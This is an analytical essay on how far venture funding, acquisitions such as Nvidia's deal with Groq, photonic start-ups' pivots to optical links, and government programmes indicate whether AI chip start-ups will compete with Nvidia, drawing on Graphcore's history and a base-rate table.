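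The total raised across a field is an even weaker indicator of any one technology's progress, since it rises and falls with interest in AI. In the third week of February 2026, four American and Canadian chip start-ups raised over $1.2 billion between them, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Week That Changed the Chip Wars*. MatX, founded by two former Google chip engineers, raised more than $500 million of it, as Bloomberg reported in *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). The others were SambaNova, Positron and Taalas, which builds a model's weights into the chip's transistors. The four designs compete with each other, so a technical advance at one would have hurt the others' prospects, and a common cause is more likely to explain the funding. *FuriosaAI, Nuvacore, D-Matrix Join Chip Funding Spree*, by Pau and Liu, reports that Nvidia's deal with Groq had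 made venture capitalists keener on chips than they had been in years. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) had already found it hard to tell which companies had something significant and which were benefiting from general enthusiasm.

Investors can profit from backing Nvidia's challengers even if none of them catches up. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* estimates that the $6 billion invested in these companies from 2016 to 2024 was worth $31 billion in October 2024, a fivefold gain on paper. The same money in Nvidia's shares would have grown 20-fold.

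### Graphcore

Graphcore shows how far funding and sales can diverge. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded the company in Bristol in 2016. Its digital chip had more than a thousand small processors, each with its own memory. In December 2018 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Turing Post, and the next year Toon forecast revenue of $1 billion by 2024. Microsoft invested in the company and began offering its chips to cloud customers in 2019. Wccftech's *Microsoft Partners With Graphcore to Power AI Applications in Azure Cloud* reported that Graphcore expected $50 million of revenue that year.

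Graphcore's revenue was $10 million, and less in each of the following years, according to XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024). In 2020 investors put in another $222 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion, up 65% in two years, even though revenue had missed the company's forecast by 80% and was falling. Someone who followed only the funding would have become more confident in Graphcore just as its sales gave reason for doubt.

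Graphcore was in serious trouble before Cerebras, Groq or SambaNova, even though its chip had good public benchmark results. In MLPerf's December 2021 training round, 16 Graphcore chips trained the image model ResNet-50 in about 28 minutes, close to the time of eight Nvidia A100s. Graphcore was also more open than the other three companies. Gwennap complained in *Where's the AI Competition?* that they had published few or no benchmarks, and suspected that their hardware was weak and their software poorly optimised.

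In 2022 Graphcore had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). That loss was about 30% of all the money it had ever raised. In October 2022, UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022) cited a report in The Times that Graphcore's deal with Microsoft was over. The venture firm Sequoia wrote down its stake in 2023, and SoftBank bought the company in July 2024 for a reported $600 million. The price was less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in, so employees with ordinary shares got nothing, as Sifted reported in *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024).

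People who knew Graphcore disagree about why it failed. Toon blamed a lack of capital, saying that the company had 500 people while its competitors had tens of thousands. Former employees told Sifted that the company had made poor commercial and technical decisions and that the AI market had moved away from its design. A researcher who had worked with Graphcore told Turing Post that its chip was sometimes better than Nvidia's, but that Nvidia's main advantage was software. Computing's *SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore* adds that US export rules forced Graphcore out of China. Toon has a point, since Cerebras raised about four times as much before it went public. But Graphcore's weak sales probably made investors less willing to fund it.

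The write-downs of 2022 were a better indicator than the funding rounds, and they came 21 months before the sale. Writing down a stake makes a fund's record look worse, so a fund has little reason to do it unless it has lost confidence in the company. But the write-downs were not conclusive, because a general downturn in technology shares led funds to write down many healthy companies that year.

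### A rough base rate

The table lists twelve AI chip start-ups founded from 2012 to 2018. The amounts are approximate and come from announcements and press reports. The last column shows whether the company's chips have reached level 3, serving frontier models at scale.

| Company, year founded | Money raised | Outcome | Level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, 2012 | $300 million | Ran out of cash in 2022, then found new investors | No |
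| Nervana, 2014 | $25 million | Intel bought it in 2016 for about $400 million and dropped its chips in 2020 | No |
| Cambricon, 2016 | Over $100 million before listing | Listed in Shanghai; sells billions of yuan of chips a year in China | Possibly |
| Cerebras, 2016 | Nearly $3 billion before listing | Listed in the US in 2026; large contract with OpenAI | Not clearly |
| Graphcore, 2016 | $700 million | SoftBank bought it in 2024 for about $600 million | No |
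| Groq, 2016 | Over $1.7 billion | Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its leaders in 2025 | No |
| Habana, 2016 | $120 million | Intel bought it in 2019 for about $2 billion; sales missed their target | No |
| Lightelligence, 2017 | Over $100 million before listing | Listed in Hong Kong in 2026; sells mostly optical links | No |
| Lightmatter, 2017 | $850 million | Moved from photonic computing to optical links | No |
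| Rain, 2017 | At least $33 million | Failed to raise $150 million in 2025 and looked for a buyer | No |
| SambaNova, 2017 | $1.5 billion | Raised $350 million of this in February 2026 | No |
| Untether AI, 2018 | $150 million | Closed in 2025 | No |

At most two of the twelve (17%) have reached level 3. None of the four far alternatives (Mythic, Lightelligence, Lightmatter and Rain) has reached it. Cambricon is a special case because American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of its home market.

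Ten of the twelve companies raised at least $100 million, including both possible successes and eight of the ten others. The likelihood ratio of a $100 million round in this group is therefore only 1.25 (100% / 80%). The true ratio is probably higher, because the table contains companies that people still write about, and a start-up that closed after raising $5 million is unlikely to be among them. Including all such start-ups would lower the share of failures with a large round. The base rate of 17% is too high for the same reason. Some of the ten others could also still reach level 3, and twelve companies are too few for a precise estimate.

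Lists of active companies have a stronger bias. Palazzolo's *AI Chip Database* counts more than 25 AI chip start-ups that have together raised over $10 billion and are worth a combined $38 billion. The average looks healthy, but it would be lower if the list included companies that had already closed.

Early investors made money, or could have, in at least five of the twelve companies: Nervana, Habana, Groq, Cerebras and Cambricon. That is more than twice as many as have reached level 3, so even investors who correctly predict which companies will be profitable to own may be poor guides to which chips will compete.

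Research papers offer a separate check on whether the money led to use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI papers mention and projects the total for 2026 from papers published by 1 June. Nvidia has 44,715 mentions, Groq 264, Cerebras 242, SambaNova 52 and Graphcore 40. The six start-ups in the index together have about 1.5% as many mentions as Nvidia, and many of the papers that mention a start-up's chips have authors from that company. The index misses most commercial use, though. For example, mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7% while Google was renting out far more of the chips.

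### Recent rounds for far alternatives

The funding rounds below are among the larger ones of 2025 and 2026 for hardware that computes by unusual physical means, plus one small round for comparison.

| Company | Hardware | Round | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | Brain-inspired, partly analogue | $475 million, December 2025 | No chip |
| Mythic | Analogue in-memory | $125 million, December 2025 | An earlier generation of small chips |
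| Neurophos | Photonic | $110 million, January 2026 | A test chip without published results |
| EnCharge AI | Analogue in-memory | Over $100 million, February 2025 | Test chips |
| Q.ANT | Photonic | €62 million, July 2025 | A processor that outsiders could try |
| Guangjiu | Photonic, for use outside data centres | Tens of millions of yuan, September 2026 | University research; customer tests planned |

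Unconventional AI raised the largest round, $475 million, although it had the least hardware. The company was only months old when investors valued it at $4.5 billion, and its founder, Naveen Rao, called the money the first phase of a plan to raise up to $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*. Fortune reports that Rao argues Groq, Cerebras and similar companies are only improving the existing digital approach. The investors were evidently paying for Rao's record, which includes founding Nervana. Nervana returned its backers many times their investment, but Intel, which bought the company, gave up on its chips. Unconventional AI's investors could likewise profit without the company producing a competitive chip.

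Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's investment firm, led Neurophos's round, which brought the company's total funding to $118 million, according to Verdict's *Neurophos raises $110m in Series A for exaflop-scale photonic AI chips*. Microsoft's venture fund also invested. ServerNews reports that the chief executive, Patrick Bowen, claims to have signed several customers, whom he declined to name, and says Microsoft is looking at the product very closely. Microsoft's investment is some evidence that experts have examined the technology. But a hyperscaler can buy a small stake just to monitor a technology, and Microsoft also invested in Graphcore and later stopped using its chips.

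Neurophos will almost certainly need more money. Graphcore lost $205 million in one year with a chip already on sale, and Neurophos plans volume production in mid-2028. Its next funding round should be more informative than the last, because Neurophos planned to give potential customers hardware to evaluate in 2026, and new investors can ask those customers what they found. A lower valuation or a long delay in raising the round would be a bad sign.

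Investors can also pay in stages, or tranches, and release each one only when the company meets a target. If a photonic start-up received half its money on signing and half once its chip ran a named language model at a stated accuracy, the second payment would be evidence that the chip had done so. None of the six companies is publicly known to have such terms. Rao's "first phase" refers to further fundraising, which depends on what investors want at the time. Tranches would be weaker evidence if the targets were secret, because a board that wants the company to survive can set easy targets or waive a missed one.

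Near alternatives still raise much more money. The six rounds in the table add up to about $900 million over nearly two years, less than the four digital start-ups raised in one week of February 2026. Investors seem to think that digital designs are a better investment, or at least one that will pay off sooner.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

A company may buy a chip start-up for its technology, for its engineers, or only to remove a competitor. The reason is rarely clear from the announcement, but it is often clear from the price and the buyer's later products.

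On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology and that its president, its founder Jonathan Ross and other staff would move to Nvidia. Groq said it would continue as an independent company and keep running its online service (StorageNewsletter, *Nvidia Signed a Special Technology Deal with Groq for $20 Billion*). Investors had valued Groq at about $6.9 billion three months earlier (CNBC, *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*).

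Nvidia's accounts put the price at $17 billion, below the $20 billion reported in the press. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). NVIDIA's quarterly report (2026) shows that nearly all of the $4.0 billion was still unpaid in late April. Part of the $3 billion difference may be pay for the staff who moved, which accountants don't count as part of a purchase price.

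Of the $17 billion, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to any separate asset. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled team, the extra profit Nvidia hopes to make by combining the two companies' designs, and whatever it was worth to stop a rival. Because the accounts can't separate these, the figures don't show that Nvidia valued the engineers about six times as much as the chip.

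US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suspected the last motive, writing to Nvidia that the deal appeared to be structured to avoid scrutiny by competition regulators (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). A licence and a round of hiring leave the start-up formally independent, but without most of the people who could develop its next chip.

Nvidia is selling Groq's chip, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only wanted to remove a competitor. It presented the chip in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) assumes, surely correctly, that Groq had done most of the development before the deal. In August, Nvidia announced that a rack with up to 256 of the chips was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it. The rack works alongside Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which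 process the prompt, while Groq's chips speed up decode. In a test by Artificial Analysis, the rack produced 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, four times the speed of the nearest rival platform.

The purchase was therefore good evidence for Groq's main idea, that fast on-chip memory is worth having for decode. Nvidia could judge the design better than almost anyone, paid about ten times what investors had put into Groq, and turned the design into a product within eight months. Groq's sales had suggested otherwise, since it had reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast by three-quarters. But the deal isn't evidence that Groq's chips could replace GPUs. They supplement a GPU system, Gemma 4 31B is far smaller than a frontier model, and no frontier developer is known to serve a substantial share of its traffic on them. The deal also ended Groq's role as a challenger,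 so as an indicator of market share it favours Nvidia.

### Purchases that led nowhere

Price is a useful first check on an acquisition. SoftBank paid less for Graphcore than investors had put in, which suggests that no other buyer thought its technology was worth much more. AMD clearly valued Untether AI's engineers, but it didn't continue the company's product. When Untether AI closed, AMD hired the team, but customers lost supply and support for the chips, as XPU.pub's *Untethered* describes.

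A high acquisition price is less conclusive. Intel bought Nervana and Habana for roughly 16 times the money invested in each. Intel is as expert a buyer as any, but it cancelled Nervana's chips and sold far fewer of Habana's than it had planned. An acquisition shows what the buyer believed when it signed. By the time shipments show whether the buyer was right, a year or two later, an observer has other evidence.

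Acquisitions are also hard to predict from earlier ones. After Untether closed, XPU.pub concluded that most struggling chip start-ups no longer seemed able even to sell themselves to a large company. Six months later, Nvidia made the largest deal in its history with one such start-up.

### Photonic companies that switched to links

A change of product can be more informative than a funding round, because companies rarely abandon years of work just to impress people. Lightmatter was founded to build photonic computers and announced one, Envise, in 2021. It later moved most of its effort to optical links between chips, and by October 2024 investors valued it at $4.4 billion because of that business. It had already fully committed to links when it published its photonic processor in April 2025.

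This is a negative signal for photonic computing. Lightmatter had enough money and engineers to develop both products, and would have had a strong reason to do so if it had expected the processor to beat GPUs within a few years.

The alternative explanation is that links were too profitable to ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of photonic companies with poor prospects in computing would switch to links, and that 20% of those with good prospects would also switch because links make money sooner. Companies with good prospects would then be one-third as likely to switch as those with poor prospects. With that likelihood ratio, a switch lowers a company's chance of success in computing from 3% to about 1%.

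Other companies have made the same move. Salience Labs, a British start-up, first raised money in 2022 for a photonic AI processor. In October 2026 it raised $125 million for optical switches, which route data between chips, from investors including AMD and Intel (Stanciuc, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*). Celestial AI, which Marvell agreed to buy in 2025, also began with plans for an accelerator. These cases shouldn't each add another factor of one-third, because the companies were all responding to the same boom in demand for links. A month before Salience's round, the Spanish company iPronics raised the same amount for the same kind of product (Optics & Photonics News, 2026, *iPronics raises US$125 million to expand optical switching for AI data centers*).

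Salience and iPronics each raised more in 2026 than Neurophos did, but neither round paid for a photonic computer. Totals for "photonics funding" therefore have to exclude such rounds to measure investment in photonic computing. Share prices can be misleading for the same reason. Lightelligence's shares rose by about 380% on their first day of trading in April 2026, Stan reports, but the company had earned only about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from computing.

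A switch in the other direction, from links to photonic processors, would be a strong positive signal. A company with a profitable links business would be unlikely to divert engineers and scarce factory capacity to processors without good results.

### Government money

Governments may fund new chips for reasons that investors don't share, such as factories and skilled jobs at home, a supply that no foreign power can cut off, or military uses. They can also accept losses that would ruin a venture fund. A grant is therefore weaker evidence that a chip will compete on the open market than a private investment of the same size would be.

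China has the clearest additional motive. Stan describes the photonic computing laboratory that Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened in June 2026 as a strategic way round American export controls. A Chinese buyer would compare a photonic processor with the best chip it can obtain, rather than the best in the world. Suppose that chip has a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's newest GPU and the photonic processor has half, all at the same price. The photonic processor would be an excellent purchase in China and a poor one elsewhere. China could therefore have reason to support photonics even if it expected quite modest performance. An alternative paradigm could also reach level 3 in China first, while Western buyers still had no use for it.

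American government programmes have long produced chips that nobody sold in volume. From 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded IBM's work on TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that had a million artificial neurons and used less than a tenth of a watt. IBM presented it in 2014, but it never became a commercial success. In 2024 DARPA gave $18.6 million to Princeton University and EnCharge AI for analogue in-memory computing. EnCharge raised more than five times as much from investors a year later, but it would take many such cases to show that DARPA's choices predict anything.

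The British agency ARIA, which funds high-risk research, has done more to produce evidence. Its nearly £100 million *Scaling Compute* programme aims to reduce the cost of computing a thousandfold, programme director Suraj Bramhavar told IT Brief UK. In its *Scaling Compute TA4 RFP* (2024), ARIA sought a separate team to develop tests of what its grant recipients built. In a second call (ARIA, 2025), it sought a team to track the industry's pace and publish updated targets for the programme. Updating the targets addresses a common fault in company claims, which is comparing a future chip with today's GPUs.

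ARIA also funds the Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can try their hardware in complete racks. The agency put in £50 million and the government has added at least £20 million. According to ARIA (2026), the lab tests new systems on real workloads and has a partnership with a £100 million government scheme that buys research and development. Start-ups rarely have access to a modern AI rack, so a weak result at the lab would be harder to blame on missing equipment. If the lab regularly published its results, including bad ones, it would be one of the best sources of evidence on far alternatives.

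### Paying for results

DARPA has a stricter model in another field. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, asks whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs. Companies go through three stages:

1. For about six months, the company describes its design and explains why it should work. DARPA pays up to $1 million.
2. For about a year, government experts examine the research plan and its risks. DARPA pays up to $15 million.
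3. The experts test the company's hardware and components. DARPA pays up to $300 million.

DARPA pays some of the money before a machine works, and it judges plans in the first two stages. But the large sum is available only to companies that have convinced independent experts, who can see data that the companies would never publish. DARPA also names the companies that advance. More than half of the first group had reached the second stage by the end of 2025.

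A similar scheme for AI hardware could be quicker and cheaper, because the goal is already clear. In the first stage, experts would check the energy budget of the complete system, including converters, lasers and memory. Many photonic and analogue proposals might fail there, after only a few weeks' work. In the second stage, the company would run a named language model of perhaps 8 billion weights on a physical chip, and testers would measure its accuracy and the share of the arithmetic done by the new device. In the third stage, a full rack would serve realistic traffic for several months beside the best GPU then on sale, with power use measured at the wall socket.

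Such a scheme would reveal most about companies that now avoid outside tests. Because the testers would choose the tasks, a company could not run many tests and announce only its best result. Companies can now skip a benchmark without penalty, but one that declined to enter this scheme would have to explain why it had turned down up to $300 million.

The scheme would still have gaps. Hyperscalers wouldn't need the money and wouldn't submit their chips. Testers might agree to keep failures confidential to attract applicants, so outsiders would have to infer them from the names missing at the next stage. A pass would also be weak evidence of future sales, as the cases of Untether AI and Graphcore show.
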